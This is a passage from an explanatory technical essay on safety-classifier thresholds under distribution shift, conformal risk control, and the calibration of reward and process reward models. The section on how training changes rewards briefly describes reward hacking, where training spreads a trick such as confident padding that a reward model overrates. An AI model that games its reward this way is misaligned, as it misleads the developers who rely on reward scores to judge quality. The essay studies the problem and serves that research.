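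The researchers trained probes on the internal activations of two such models, using one of two benchmarks of safe and unsafe requests (VSCBench or MSSBench), and tested them on the other. They set the thresholds for a 5% false-positive rate on the training benchmark. Thresholds set on VSCBench flagged 1.7% to 13.6% of the harmless requests in MSSBench, while thresholds set on MSSBench flagged 48% to 79.5% of those in VSCBench.

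Zhang and colleagues then set new thresholds from the harmless scores on the second benchmark. They had decided to count a new threshold as successful if its false-positive rate was between 2% and 10% and the probe caught at least 60% as many harmful requests as it would with a threshold chosen using the test labels. The new thresholds met this criterion in all 16 configurations of each model.

A rate near 5% was almost guaranteed, because the researchers set and tested the new thresholds on the same harmless requests. The repaired probes were also nearly useless. In the standard arrangement, with the image before the text, they caught on average only 6% to 14% of harmful requests, while flagging 5% of all requests at random would have caught about 5%. Even with thresholds chosen using the test labels, they caught only 7% to 15%, whereas probes trained on the second benchmark caught 34% to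 89%.

On the new benchmark, the scores were poor at ranking harmful requests above harmless ones, with AUROCs between 0.48 and 0.67, and a new threshold can't fix that. The new threshold would still flag about 5% of harmless requests, as planned, so a company that watched only its false-positive rate would think the problem was solved.

### Thresholds with a guarantee

*Conformal risk control* adds a statistical guarantee to this kind of rule. We first define a loss between 0 and 1 for each text, such as 1 for a false alarm and 0 otherwise. The loss must never rise as we move the threshold in the cautious direction, which for false alarms means upwards. *Conformal Risk Control* (2022) then amounts to choosing the least cautious threshold that satisfies

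(total loss on the n calibration texts + 1) / (n + 1) ≤ α

The extra 1 in the numerator allows for the worst possible loss on the next text. With 200 harmless texts and a 5% limit on false alarms, at most nine may exceed the threshold, instead of ten, because (9 + 1)/201 is just under 5%.

The proof relies on *exchangeability*, which means that every ordering of the calibration texts and the next text is equally likely. The next harmless text is therefore equally likely to take any of the 201 places in a ranking by score. The system flags it only if it ranks in the top ten, which has a probability of 10/201. As *Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction* (2024) explains, this probability is an average over possible calibration sets as well as new texts, so the rate for a single threshold can be higher.

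If real users' prompts tend to score higher than the calibration prompts, the next prompt is no longer equally likely to take each rank. It lands in the top ten more often than 10 times in 201, so the guarantee fails. *Non-Exchangeable Conformal Risk Control* (2023) describes this dependence on exchangeability as a limitation of the original method.

The size of the shift limits how much a threshold's false-positive rate can change. We can measure the shift by the *total variation distance*, the largest difference between the old and new probabilities of any set of harmless scores. The scores above τ are one such set, so the false-positive rate can't change by more than this distance. A distance of 0.03 could raise a 5% rate to at most 8%. In experiments on AI agents' tool calls, *Beyond Aggregate Risk* (2026) reports that violations under fixed thresholds increased with the distance. It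 recommends estimating the distance regularly and resetting the threshold before violations become likely. This avoids unnecessary resets, which can make a system less useful when the shift is small.

### A threshold that mostly survived

Some thresholds do stay within their intended error limits in a new domain. *CARE* (Bedi, Lin and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that checks medical summaries written by a language model. One part flags important sentences in the source that the summary may have left out. The researchers set its thresholds so that, on average, it would miss at most 15% of the real omissions in a document. Unlike the budgets above, which limit false alarms, this target limits missed problems.

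Researchers took the thresholds from each of five datasets, ranging from radiology reports to biomedical articles, and used them on the other four. The missed share was at most 15% in 19 of the 20 transfers and 15.5% in the other, from discharge summaries to hospital records.

The procedure required 95% confidence that the true share of missed omissions was below the limit, so the thresholds missed only 2% to 10% of omissions on their own datasets. A shift in the data could raise that share by several percentage points without exceeding the limit.

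This caution would take up clinicians' time. Even without any transfer, the system flagged 62% to 72% of the source sentences for them to check in three of the datasets. Transferred thresholds could be even more cautious. On radiology reports they missed about 0.5% of omissions, compared with 2.1% for the threshold set on those reports, so they were probably flagging many sentences that didn't need checking. Also, GPT-5 identified the omissions, and clinicians sometimes disagreed with it.

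A second part of the system flags sentences in the summary that the source doesn't support. The chance that a document contains such a sentence unflagged was supposed to stay below 15%. When Bedi and colleagues set the threshold on short discharge summaries and tested it on long ones, the rate was 17.5%, compared with 12.7% when the lengths were mixed. Longer documents have more places to miss an error, and this part had a smaller margin below its limit.

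Slack isn't enough if the new domain is much harder. Kotte (2026), in *When Can Conformal Risk Control Certify LLM Outputs?*, used thresholds to decide whether to release or withhold a language model's answers. The tasks were finding names in text and answering factual questions. The thresholds were meant to keep the error rate among released answers below 10%, but when they were carried from one dataset to another, the error rate broke this limit in 14 of 16 cases.

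The models were wrong 40% to 84% of the time on the new datasets, which makes the limit hard to meet with any threshold. Suppose 40 of 100 answers are wrong. Even a perfect score, which withheld only wrong answers, would have to withhold a third of all the answers before 90% of the rest were right. In general, when a share μ of answers is wrong and the limit is α, the system must withhold at least

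(μ − α) / (1 − α)

of its answers. For an error rate of 84% and a limit of 10%, that is 82%.

Kotte also tried adjusting the threshold after each answer, using feedback on whether the answer was right. When the data changed gradually, this reduced the share of configurations that broke the limit from 60% to 4% in one test. But it still failed on 14 of the 16 transfers at every speed of adjustment. A monitor that also got feedback on withheld answers never broke the limit, but only by withholding answers whenever it couldn't certify them. Most companies don't check the answers they withhold, so they would have to pay for that feedback.

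### Holding false alarms or detection constant

Tehabsim and colleagues changed the harmless prompts but not the jailbreaks. Detection therefore stayed constant under the old threshold, while false alarms rose. Resetting the threshold kept false alarms close to the budget but reduced detection.

An example with invented numbers shows why no third threshold would have kept both. Suppose harmless texts have scores in a bell curve around 0, harmful texts have scores in a bell curve around 3, and both curves have a standard deviation of 1. The scorer then moves to a new domain where harmless texts score 1 point higher on average:

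| | Threshold | False-positive rate | True-positive rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Old domain | 1.64 | 5% | 91% |
| New domain, same threshold | 1.64 | 26% | 91% |
| New domain, threshold reset | 2.64 | 5% | 64% |

Any threshold between 1.64 and 2.64 makes both error rates worse than they were in the old domain. No threshold can restore both, because the score curves for harmless and harmful texts now overlap more. If harmful texts also scored 1 point higher in the new domain, a threshold of 2.64 would restore both rates. A company that has only harmless texts from the new domain can't tell whether the scores of harmful texts have risen too.

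Whoever sets the threshold has to decide whether limiting false alarms or missed attacks matters more. *Prompt Injection Detection is Regime-Dependent* (2026) argues for limits on false alarms, because blocking legitimate prompts interrupts people's work and makes them trust the safeguard less. *Risk-certified prompt optimization for LLM-as-a-judge guardrails* (2026) instead caps the share of attacks that an LLM judge may miss, then searches for instructions to the judge that let through as many harmless prompts as possible. That makes sense where a single missed attack could do serious harm.

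Holding detection constant is harder because it requires labeled harmful texts from the new domain. If 1% of traffic is harmful, a company would have to read about 20,000 texts to find 200 harmful ones, but only about 202 to find 200 harmless ones. If it read only texts with high scores, it would leave out the harmful texts that the scorer misses and overestimate detection.

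## Does a reward model's score have an absolute meaning?

Developers train most reward models only on people's choices between two answers to the same prompt. Some then apply a fixed cut-off to the reward, for example to select training data. Such a cut-off may not mean the same thing for every prompt, even on text similar to what the reward model was trained on.

### What comparisons leave open

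The standard training method uses the *Bradley-Terry model*, a formula from 1952 for paired contests. Each item i has a positive strength p_i, and

P(i beats j) = p_i / (p_i + p_j)

Lambert (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, derives the training loss from this formula. A neural network can output any number, so we write each strength as exp(r), where r is the reward. Dividing the top and bottom by exp(r_i) then gives

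P(i beats j) = exp(r_i) / (exp(r_i) + exp(r_j)) = σ(r_i − r_j)

Let r(x, y) be the reward for answer y to prompt x. If a person chose y_c and rejected y_r, the loss for that comparison is

−ln σ(r(x, y_c) − r(x, y_r))

Minimising the average loss makes the choices in the data as likely as possible. But suppose we add a number c(x) to the reward of every answer, where c(x) may depend on the prompt but not on the answer:

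[r(x, y_c) + c(x)] − [r(x, y_r) + c(x)] = r(x, y_c) − r(x, y_r)

Adding the same number to the scores of all answers to a prompt doesn't change the loss, because the number cancels when two scores are compared. The comparisons therefore determine the differences between those scores, but not a zero point shared across prompts. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a book on deep learning theory, proves the same result and concludes that a reward model is "not an absolute measurement device".

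Suppose one prompt asks for a limerick and another asks a tax question. Each has a good, a middling and a poor answer, and we would call the two good answers equally good, and so on down. A reward model gives these scores:

| | Limerick | Tax question |
|---|---|---|
| Good answer | 1.8 | −0.2 |
| Middling answer | 1.0 | −1.0 |
| Poor answer | 0.5 | −1.5 |

The two columns differ by 2 in every row. In both, the good answer has a σ(1.3) = 79% chance of beating the poor one, so we can't tell from the training data that anything is wrong. But a cut-off of 0 accepts all three limericks, including the poor one, and rejects all three tax answers, including the good one. If we added 2 to every reward for the tax question, the loss would stay the same, but the cut-off would accept all six answers.

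*The Hitchhiker's Guide to System 1 Models* recommends adding a calibration layer that converts rewards to probabilities before anyone uses them for safety decisions. A layer that takes only the reward as input can't correct the order of the scores in this example, because any increasing map would still give the poor limerick a higher probability than the good tax answer.

The offset does no harm in the main uses of reward models. It leaves the order of the answers to one prompt unchanged, so it doesn't affect which one a developer picks as the best. In the usual kind of reinforcement learning, a penalty keeps the trained model close to a reference model π_ref. As Balashankar, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *InfAlign*, explain, the best possible trained model then gives each answer a probability proportional to

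π_ref(y | x) × exp(r(x, y) / β)

where β sets the strength of the penalty. Adding c(x) multiplies the weight of every answer to that prompt by the same factor, so the probabilities stay the same.

### Calibrated preferences

A plain reward model can still be calibrated in one sense, because we can check its predicted probability that a person prefers y₁ to y₂, which is σ(r(x, y₁) − r(x, y₂)). If two rewards differ by 1.1, the model predicts a 75% chance that a person will prefer the higher-scoring answer. It is calibrated if people prefer the higher-scoring answer in 75% of such pairs, and if the predicted and actual rates also match for every other difference.

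*WILDREWARD* (Peng, Qi and colleagues, 2026) tested two reward models on a benchmark of answer pairs, fitting Platt scaling to the score differences on half the pairs and measuring calibration on the other half. The expected calibration error was 2.8% for the paper's own model, WildReward, and 8.8% for ArmoRM, an older one. Because the fit used labels from the same benchmark, these figures don't show how well calibrated the probabilities would be on other data.

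The idea extends to more than two answers. With four, the probability that answer i is the best is exp(r_i) divided by the sum of exp(r_j) over all four, and any offset for the prompt cancels again. *Calibrated Preference Learning* (2026) tests Bradley-Terry reward models on prompts with four candidate answers, one of which is correct. Its main plot covers the ten best-calibrated models from a public leaderboard, so typical models are probably less well calibrated than the plot suggests.

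Changes to the loss can spoil even this kind of calibration. Lambert describes the loss used for Meta's Llama 2, which subtracts a margin m from the reward difference, with a larger m when annotators have a stronger preference. Suppose 80% of people prefer one answer and m is always 1. The loss is then lowest when σ of the reward difference is about 90%, which overstates the preference. Meta dropped the margin for Llama 3 because the improvements from it were diminishing.

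A calibrated preference also doesn't tell us whether either answer is any good. People may reliably prefer one dangerous answer to another.

### Why the offset isn't random

Training still gives each prompt some offset, and these offsets follow patterns. Sun, Shen and Ton (2024), in *Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling*, point out that each answer usually appears in just one comparison, which is far too few to estimate a separate reward for each answer. The model therefore has to predict rewards from features of the text. Because all prompts share the same network weights, similar prompts tend to get similar offsets. Sun and colleagues show that a network can learn the true reward up to an additive constant, under assumptions about how smoothly that reward varies. But if the network gave all tax questions an offset of −2, comparisons between answers to the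 same tax question would not correct it.

The mix of training data also affects the offsets. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) lists length bias, the tendency of longer answers to score higher, among the limitations of reward models. A model that learns from essay prompts that people prefer longer answers may give low rewards to one-line answers to arithmetic questions. When both answers in a pair are one line long, the low rewards cancel and don't increase the training loss.

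Regularisation also affects the absolute level of the scores. Many reward models end in a layer that computes a weighted sum of features and adds a constant. The constant cancels in every comparison, so the loss never moves it from its starting value. The same is true of the layer's weights on features that depend only on the prompt. Weight decay, a common form of regularisation, shrinks both the constant and these weights towards zero.

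A model's offsets may therefore be small or predictable enough for a cut-off to work on a narrow range of prompts. But retraining the model on a different mix of data could change the offsets, even if its accuracy on pairs stays the same.

### Average reward and human ratings

When Meta developed the Llama 2 chat models in 2023, its researchers argued that a reward score could be used to measure a single answer, even though they had trained the reward models to compare pairs of answers. Three annotators rated each answer in a test set on a seven-point scale, and the average reward rose with the human rating for both helpfulness and safety. The researchers therefore called the reward models well calibrated with human preferences.

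The average reward can rise with quality even when a single cut-off fails to separate good answers from poor ones. In the limerick and tax example, the average reward is −0.5 for poor answers, 0 for middling ones and 0.8 for good ones. A plot of those averages would look much like Meta's, but a cut-off of 0 would accept the poor limerick and reject the good tax answer. To rule out the same problem in Meta's case, we would need to know how much the rewards for equally rated answers vary between prompts.

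Meta also used average rewards to compare successive versions of its chat model. Offsets don't affect this comparison if both versions answer the same prompts, because each prompt adds the same constant to both averages. They matter more when the prompts change. Rewards fell over successive batches of training prompts, which Meta's researchers took as a sign that the prompts were getting harder. They may be right, but rewards would also fall if the newer prompts were of a kind with a lower offset.

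Balashankar and colleagues concluded that reward models are typically miscalibrated, which sounds like the opposite of Meta's conclusion. They trained a reward model on people's preferences for helpful answers and scored 100 answers to each of 10 random prompts. They plotted each answer's score against its rank among the answers to the same prompt. If the model were calibrated, the points for every prompt would lie on the diagonal. For most prompts, the points were well away from it, by an amount that varied between prompts.

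But "calibrated" here means that the score matches the answer's rank within its prompt, not that it matches human ratings or observed frequencies. A reward that measured quality perfectly could still fail this test. If a prompt is so easy that all 100 answers are excellent, they should all score high, even though their ranks will still run from bottom to top. The plot shows that the same reward can correspond to very different ranks, but either offsets or real differences in quality could cause this, so the plot is compatible with Meta's finding.

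### Scoring an answer against others to the same prompt

The simplest way to remove the offset is to subtract the reward of a reference answer y_ref to the same prompt:

r(x, y) − r(x, y_ref)

Now c(x) cancels, and zero means "as good as the reference". If the reference answer is poor, a positive score means little.

We can also subtract the average reward for the prompt. The limericks average 1.1 and the tax answers −0.9, so the good, middling and poor answers score 0.7, −0.1 and −0.6 in both columns. A cut-off of 0 accepts only the two good answers. *Intra-Trajectory Consistency for Reward Modeling* (2025) centres rewards this way within each preference pair, because the sigmoids of raw rewards are often close to 0 or 1. With only two answers, centring always puts one above zero and the other equally far below, even if both are excellent or both are bad.

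The average has to be computed separately for each prompt. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* suggests subtracting a running mean of rewards, which would subtract roughly the same number from the scores for every prompt. In the example, the overall mean is 0.1, and subtracting it doesn't change any of the six decisions.

Balashankar and colleagues replace the reward with a quantile. They sample K answers z₁, …, z_K to the prompt from the reference model and compute

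C(x, y) = (number of z with a lower reward + half the number of ties) / K

The reward model scores an answer with C = 0.9 above about 90% of the reference model's answers. The order of the answers stays the same, apart from new ties. Applying a strictly increasing function to the rewards does not change C, even if the function differs between prompts. With K = 100, as in the paper's experiments, there is a 95% chance that the estimates for all answers to a prompt are within 0.14 of their true values.

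Training with C as the reward gave a better trade-off between beating the reference model and staying close to it on two of three tasks, and matched the best existing methods on the third. It also performed about as well as GRPO, a training algorithm that adjusts rewards within each prompt using fresh answers from the model being trained. A larger reward model, which agreed with human preferences about 77% of the time, judged the results.

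However, a high quantile doesn't mean that an answer is acceptable. By construction, about 10% of the reference model's answers to any prompt score above 0.9. If the reference model answers a medical question wrongly 100 times, the least wrong answer still scores near 1. Like reference answers and centring, quantiles give a relative score.

### Comparing answers to different prompts

Annotators could also compare an answer to one prompt with an answer to another. The model's prediction is then

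σ(r(x₁, y₁) − r(x₂, y₂))

and the offsets c(x₁) and c(x₂) no longer cancel unless they are equal. In the example, the model gives the good tax answer only a σ(−0.7) = 33% chance of beating the poor limerick. If most annotators preferred the tax answer, training would move the two sets of rewards closer together. With enough comparisons to link all the prompts, only one constant for the whole dataset would remain open.

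Sun and colleagues argue that restricting comparisons to a single prompt has no inherent advantage, and they give a theoretical case that comparing across prompts makes annotation more effective. They aim to improve ranking, however, which doesn't require a meaningful zero. Comparisons across prompts give a common scale, but the scores on it are still relative, because the comparisons would be the same even if every answer in the dataset were unacceptable.

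Annotators may also find these comparisons hard. Someone choosing between a limerick and a tax calculation needs instructions on what "better" means, and different instructions would give different offsets.

### Labeling each answer on its own

Lambert explains that developers train an *outcome reward model* to predict whether an answer is correct, using answers individually labeled as correct or incorrect. Its output is a probability of correctness, so calibration has its ordinary meaning. The labels must be used individually, because a model trained on pairs of one correct and one incorrect answer is, as Lambert notes, still a Bradley-Terry model, and its training does not determine its offsets.

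Meta did something similar for safety in Llama 2, adding a loss term that trained the reward model to tell safe answers from unsafe ones. At a fixed cut-off, the share of unsafe answers the model caught rose from 73% to 90%. Its accuracy on pairs rose only from 63.7% to 64.5%, so that measure alone would have missed most of the effect. Some of the rise in unsafe answers caught may have come from the model flagging more answers of every kind.

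Peng and colleagues took their labels from what chatbot users wrote next. They used a language model to sort the users' replies in WildChat conversations and kept about 186,000 examples with one of four labels: explicit rejection (1), error correction (2), positive engagement (3) and explicit satisfaction (4). WildReward predicts the probability that the label is above 1, above 2 and above 3, and its score is

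R = 1 + P(label > 1) + P(label > 2) + P(label > 3)

This is the expected label. If the three probabilities are 0.9, 0.6 and 0.1, the score is 2.6.

The researchers tested whether scores were comparable across prompts by pooling 948 other conversations, each with positive or negative feedback, and computing one AUROC for all of them. WildReward did significantly better than several Bradley-Terry models, but it had an advantage because the test labels came from the same source and labeling process as its training data. On RewardBench, a standard test of choosing between two answers, WildReward scored 86.0%, while the best Bradley-Terry model scored 95.1%.

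WildReward's scores are absolute, but they measure user satisfaction, which isn't always the same as quality. Some users complained when a chatbot correctly refused a sensitive request, and the researchers corrected 572 labels based on such complaints. With these corrections, the smaller version of WildReward preferred the refusal in 90.4% of tests where refusing was right, compared with 28.5% without them.

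*Learning Ordinal Probabilistic Reward from Preferences* (2026) combines preferences with quality labels. Its model gives each answer a probability for every rating from 1 to 9, and the probability that the chosen answer beats the rejected one is

Σ P(chosen answer rates s) × P(rejected answer rates below s)

summed over the nine ratings. Preferences alone still don't fix the level. A pair that certainly rates 9 and 8 has the same predicted preference as one that certainly rates 3 and 2. The researchers therefore labeled answers as good, normal or bad, and trained the model to put them in the ranges 7 to 9, 4 to 6 and 1 to 3.

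They measured calibration on RewardBench using these three ranges. The ECE was 26.7% for the original language model, 10.6% after training on preferences and 5.2% after training on both preferences and quality labels. Preferences alone may have helped this much because the original model had already partly learned what a rating of 2 or 8 means. On 200 answers that experts had picked, 100 as clearly good and 100 as clearly bad, the final model mostly used the top and bottom ranges. This test left out middling answers, which a cut-off also has to handle.

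These scores are absolute to the extent that "good" means the same thing for every prompt. An AI system did much of the labeling for the general data, with simple manual correction. According to the paper, this may have introduced errors on tasks without a clearly correct answer.

### Letting people reject every answer

Rho and Lee (2025), in *Best of mini-N in-loop Sampling*, keep the comparisons but let annotators reject all the answers. Rejection has a fixed reward of 0, which makes the probabilities

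P(choose y_i) = exp(R_i) / (1 + Σ exp(R_j))

P(reject all) = 1 / (1 + Σ exp(R_j))

Dividing one by the other and taking the logarithm gives

R_i = ln P(choose y_i) − ln P(reject all)

Adding a constant to every reward now changes the model's predictions. If two answers have rewards of 1.2 and −0.5, the model predicts that 20% of annotators will reject both. Adding 2 to each reward lowers this to 3%, and we can test these predictions against data. For a single answer, σ(R) is the predicted probability that an annotator accepts it, so we can check its calibration in the usual way.

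The zero point is now absolute because an answer with R = 0 is borderline for any prompt, but the standard for acceptance may vary across prompts. Rho and Lee write the reward as an answer's underlying quality minus a threshold C(x), which they expect to be higher for a factual question than for a creative one. Two answers with the same R are therefore equally acceptable for their prompts, though one may be of much higher quality.

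Annotators for the HelpSteer2-Preference dataset could say that neither answer was valid, but its developers left those cases out of the training data.

Developers who use the rejections have to keep them in their natural proportion. Suppose annotators reject both answers 10% of the time and choose each answer 45% of the time. If a developer resamples the data so that all three outcomes are equally common, every reward falls by ln(0.45/0.10) ≈ 1.5. An answer that should score 1 then scores −0.5, and the system rejects it. Label shift causes the same kind of constant change in the log-odds.

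Even a correct zero isn't a safe cut-off for the best of many answers, because picking the highest score favours answers that the model overrates. Suppose 95% of answers to a hard prompt score below 0. The chance that at least one of 16 scores above 0 is then 56%. Rho and Lee raise the cut-off to a value τ that satisfies

F(τ)^N = F(0)

where F(s) is the share of answers to hard prompts that score at most s, and N is the number of answers. In this example, τ would be the score that only about 0.3% of answers exceed.

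They tested this with a small language model that continued film reviews. Unacceptable answers passed a cut-off of 0 for 104 of 1,000 prompts when the model wrote one answer, and for 210 when the system picked the best of 32. With the raised cut-offs, the system drew 16 answers, and 16 more only if none of those passed. This reduced the number to 63, with little loss in average quality.

However, the labels were synthetic. They came from a sentiment classifier with random noise added to its scores, and an answer counted as acceptable if the classifier rated it more likely positive than negative. Rejection had the same score for every prompt, so the experiment didn't test whether a model can learn a threshold for acceptability that differs between prompts, such as a tax question and a request for a limerick.

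## How do reward models behave outside their training data?

If a reward model is calibrated on one set of answer pairs, the difference between two rewards correctly predicts how often people will prefer the higher-scoring answer. On a different set of pairs, people may prefer the higher-scoring answer more or less often than the same difference predicts.

Lin, Seto and colleagues (2024), in *On the Limited Generalization Capability of the Implicit Reward Model*, distinguish two ways the pairs can change. In a *prompt shift*, people ask for different things, as when a developer trains a reward model on summaries of Reddit posts and then uses it on summaries of news articles. In a *response shift*, the prompts stay the same but the answers come from a different source.

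Response shift is hard to avoid. Each new chatbot's answers differ in length, formatting, phrasing and types of mistakes, so they can be unlike the reward model's training data even when the prompts are familiar. Reinforcement learning causes the same problem within a single training run, because the reward model scores answers from a model that changes with every update. Even preference data collected from the starting version gradually goes out of date.

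### One reward model in four languages

LeVine, Pikus and colleagues (2023), in *A Baseline Analysis of Reward Models' Ability To Accurately Analyze Foundation Models*, made an early measurement of both shifts. They tested one reward model, which the open-source project OpenAssistant had built on the language model DeBERTa, on pairs of English summaries that people had compared. The prompt was the text to summarise and the response was the summary. They then machine-translated the prompts, the summaries or both into French, Spanish and German, and averaged the results over the three languages:

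| Prompts | Summaries | Accuracy | ECE | Accuracy + ECE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | English | 72.3% | 14.5% | 86.8% |
| Translated | English | 70.3% | 10.8% | 81.1% |
| English | Translated | 65.7% | 20.0% | 85.7% |
| Translated | Translated | 64.4% | 19.8% | 84.2% |

Accuracy is the share of pairs in which the reward model gave the higher reward to the summary people preferred. The last column equals the model's average confidence if it was overconfident at every confidence level. On that assumption, translating the summaries cut accuracy by almost 7 points but confidence by only about 1. Translating the prompts cut accuracy by 2 points and confidence by almost 6, so calibration improved.

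Even when LeVine and colleagues replaced the prompts with random words, accuracy and confidence fell less than they expected. This is partly a bad sign, because a reward model that barely uses the source text can't measure whether a summary is faithful to it, although unfamiliar source text also can't distort its scores much.

The researchers varied the size of the shift by inserting, deleting or replacing words at random. With moderate scrambling of the summaries, accuracy fell faster than confidence, which made the model overconfident. With extreme scrambling, confidence fell too, and the ECE was lower than on normal English. The lower ECE does not show that the model was useful, because a model that is 50% confident and right half the time has a low ECE but cannot help choose a summary.

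Scrambling words is a poor model of real shifts, and LeVine and colleagues explicitly don't claim that it represents any. When many words are scrambled, it is unclear whether people's original choice between two summaries still applies. A new chatbot writes fluent answers, which may not lower the reward model's confidence as nonsense does. The results for moderate scrambling are probably more relevant, and the translation results resembled those for scrambling about 15% of words. But translation can also introduce errors or remove differences between summaries, which may account for some of the lost accuracy.

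The researchers also tried to detect unfamiliar pairs from the rewards alone, using

−ln(exp(r₁) + exp(r₂))

This gave an AUROC of 0.73 for translated summaries and 0.63 for translated prompts. One weakness is that a familiar prompt with an unusually low offset could be misclassified as unfamiliar.

### Rewards without a reward model

*Direct preference optimisation*, or DPO, trains a chatbot on preference pairs without a separate reward model. The trained chatbot still implies a reward for each answer:

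r(x, y) = β ln [π_DPO(y | x) / π_ref(y | x)]

Here π_ref is the model before training and β is a constant. An answer gets a high reward if training made it more likely. Some developers use these rewards to label new pairs.

Lin and colleagues compared implied rewards with ordinary, explicit reward models. They trained both kinds on each of three preference datasets and tested them on the same dataset and on five others. These are the average accuracies over the three training datasets:

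| Base model | Explicit, same dataset | Explicit, other datasets | Implied, same dataset | Implied, other datasets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2B | 74.5% | 64.0% | 73.4% | 60.3% |
| Gemma 7B | 77.8% | 67.5% | 78.8% | 66.1% |
| Mistral 7B | 77.6% | 67.3% | 77.8% | 64.1% |

Explicit reward models and implied rewards did about equally well on familiar data, but on other datasets the explicit models lost about 10 points and the implied rewards about 13. These losses reflect several shifts at once. The datasets have different prompts and responses, and people labeled some while GPT-4 labeled others, so the standard for a better response may have changed too. The study therefore also tested a prompt shift and a response shift separately, and the explicit reward model did better in both cases.

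The difference also affected training. After two rounds of further training, a small chatbot's win rate against GPT-4 was 13.9% with explicit rewards and 11.1% with implied ones.

Lin and colleagues didn't measure calibration, but a 10-point drop in accuracy makes calibration harder to maintain, because average confidence would have to fall by 10 points too. In the translation experiment, average confidence hardly fell when the responses changed.

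### What happens in other languages?

Later work on languages has also mostly measured accuracy. *Implicit Cross-Lingual Rewarding for Efficient Multilingual Preference Alignment* (2025) tested the implied reward of a model trained on English preferences. Accuracy was 71% in English, 69% in French, 67% in German, 62% in Russian and 61% in Spanish. Spanish was the easiest of the three foreign languages for LeVine and colleagues' reward model, so a language that works well with one reward model may not work well with another.

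A bias towards one language causes more trouble when a group of answers to the same prompt contains several languages, because an offset that depends on the answer's language doesn't cancel within the group the way one that depends only on the prompt does. *Learning to Route Languages for Multilingual Policy Optimization* (2026) addresses this kind of bias in a reward that measures how similar two texts are in meaning. The bias differed between language pairs, and adjusting the scores by their means or quantiles before comparing answers improved the results. This reward was not a trained reward model, though the same adjustment could be applied to one.

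### How training changes what a reward means

In reinforcement learning, the reward model helps cause the distribution shift that makes its scores unreliable. Suppose 100 of the starting model's answers have a reward of 2. Of these, 90 are good, and the other 10 score that high only because they use a trick the reward model overrates, such as confident padding. If training makes the good answers twice as common and the others 20 times as common, there will be 180 good answers and 200 that use the trick. The chance that an answer with a reward of 2 is good falls from 90% to 47%.

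Selecting answers by their reward wouldn't have this effect by itself. If we draw 16 answers to a prompt from a fixed model and keep the one with the highest reward, high rewards become more common, but the share of good answers at each reward stays the same. The ideal result of training with a penalty for moving away from the starting model has the same property, because it multiplies the probability of all answers with the same reward by the same factor. Real training can depart from this ideal because it adjusts weights that affect every answer, so a trick that raises the reward on many prompts may spread faster than the skill needed to answer each one well. Training can also produce higher rewards than the starting model ever got, and nobody has checked the calibration of those rewards.

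Average rewards can mislead even when the reward is used only to choose among answers. Suppose the reward is an answer's true quality plus an independent error, and both are normally distributed with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. The highest-scoring of 16 answers then has an average reward of about 2.5 but an average quality of only about 1.25, so the reward makes the improvement look twice as large as it is.

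*CHARM* (Zhu, Tan and colleagues, 2026) comes close to measuring how reward models behave outside their training data. Zhu, Tan and colleagues scored chatbots' answers to 805 questions with several reward models and compared the results with ratings from Chatbot Arena, where people vote between answers from two anonymous chatbots. Average rewards mostly rose with the human ratings, but some chatbots, all trained with preference optimisation, scored far too high for their human ratings.

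To measure the error, the researchers compared the win rate that the rewards predict against a reference chatbot with the win rate that the human ratings imply:

mismatch = |predicted − human| / max(human, 1 − human)

The reward model Skywork, with GPT-4o-mini as the reference, had a mismatch of 0.155 for Google's Gemma-2-9b-it and 0.639 for a version trained further with SimPO, a method related to DPO. For example, if people preferred the SimPO version 40% of the time, a mismatch of 0.639 in its favour would mean that Skywork predicted a win rate of 78%.

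This comparison is between two finished chatbots, so it doesn't show how the error grows during training. Zhu and colleagues also used an existing SimPO version rather than training one against the reward models they were testing. Direct training against a reward model could produce a larger error, because the chatbot would learn that model's weaknesses.

The CHARM correction adds a constant to the overrated chatbot's rewards so that its average predicted win rate matches the human one. It then relabels pairs of answers using the adjusted rewards and retrains the reward model. This raised Skywork's accuracy on the chat section of RM-Bench, a test of choosing between two answers, from 68.7% to 73.9%. But one constant can't be right for every kind of prompt, since the mismatch ranged from 0.32 on maths and reasoning to 0.89 on factual questions.

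The relabeling also reversed a preference for emojis. Emojis had appeared 2.4 times as often in the chosen answers as in the rejected ones, but afterwards they appeared only 0.6 times as often. Overall chatbot ratings don't measure how much people like emojis, so this may be an overcorrection.

### Scoring the steps of a solution

A *process reward model* scores each step of a solution, and developers often read the score as the chance that the solution will end in a correct answer. Park, Greenewald and colleagues (2025), in *Know What You Don't Know*, checked this for a model trained to score mathematics. They had six language models write partial solutions, then had each model finish its own solutions many times and counted how often the answer was right. MATH500 resembles the process reward model's usual problems, while AIME is a harder competition:

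| Model writing the solutions | ECE on MATH500 | ECE on AIME |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 27.9% | 23.6% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 23.7% | 28.4% |
| Qwen-2.5-1.5B | 15.5% | 40.1% |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 9.8% | 35.5% |
| R1-Llama-8B | 13.1% | 47.6% |
| R1-Qwen-7B | 11.0% | 50.8% |

The harder problems increased the error for five of the six models, mostly because the scores were too high. The exception, Llama-3.2-1B, solved fewer than 1% of the AIME problems, so its scores were also much too high.

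The error also varies a lot within each column. A strong model might correctly finish 90% of the time from a partial solution where a weak one would nearly always fail. The process reward model's input doesn't include which model will continue, so its score can't be right for both. This is a conditional shift, because the same text has a different chance of success depending on which model continues it.

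These errors matter when a developer uses the score to decide how many attempts to make. If each attempt succeeds with probability p, the number needed for a 99% chance of at least one success is

ln(0.01) / ln(1 − p)

rounded up. This is 2 attempts for p = 0.9 and 44 for p = 0.1. With the original scores, R1-Qwen-7B made about one attempt per MATH500 problem and got 75.7% right, compared with 86.4% when it always made 64. After Park and colleagues retrained the scorer's final layer on that model's own success rates, it made about 20 attempts and got 85.7%.

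In *VersaPRM*, Zeng, Zhang and colleagues (2025) tested mathematics process reward models on other subjects. They had a language model answer each question 16 times and compared a plain majority vote with a vote weighted by the reward model's scores. Weighting by the scores of Qwen's mathematics model raised accuracy by 4.8 percentage points in mathematics and 2.9 in physics, but by only about 0.3 in law and philosophy, which is less than one question out of the roughly 150 in each subject.

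A process reward model that Zeng and colleagues trained on many subjects raised accuracy in law by 7.9 points. Qwen's model raised it by 1.3 points in the same comparison, which left room for improvement. These results measure how useful the scores are, not whether they are calibrated.

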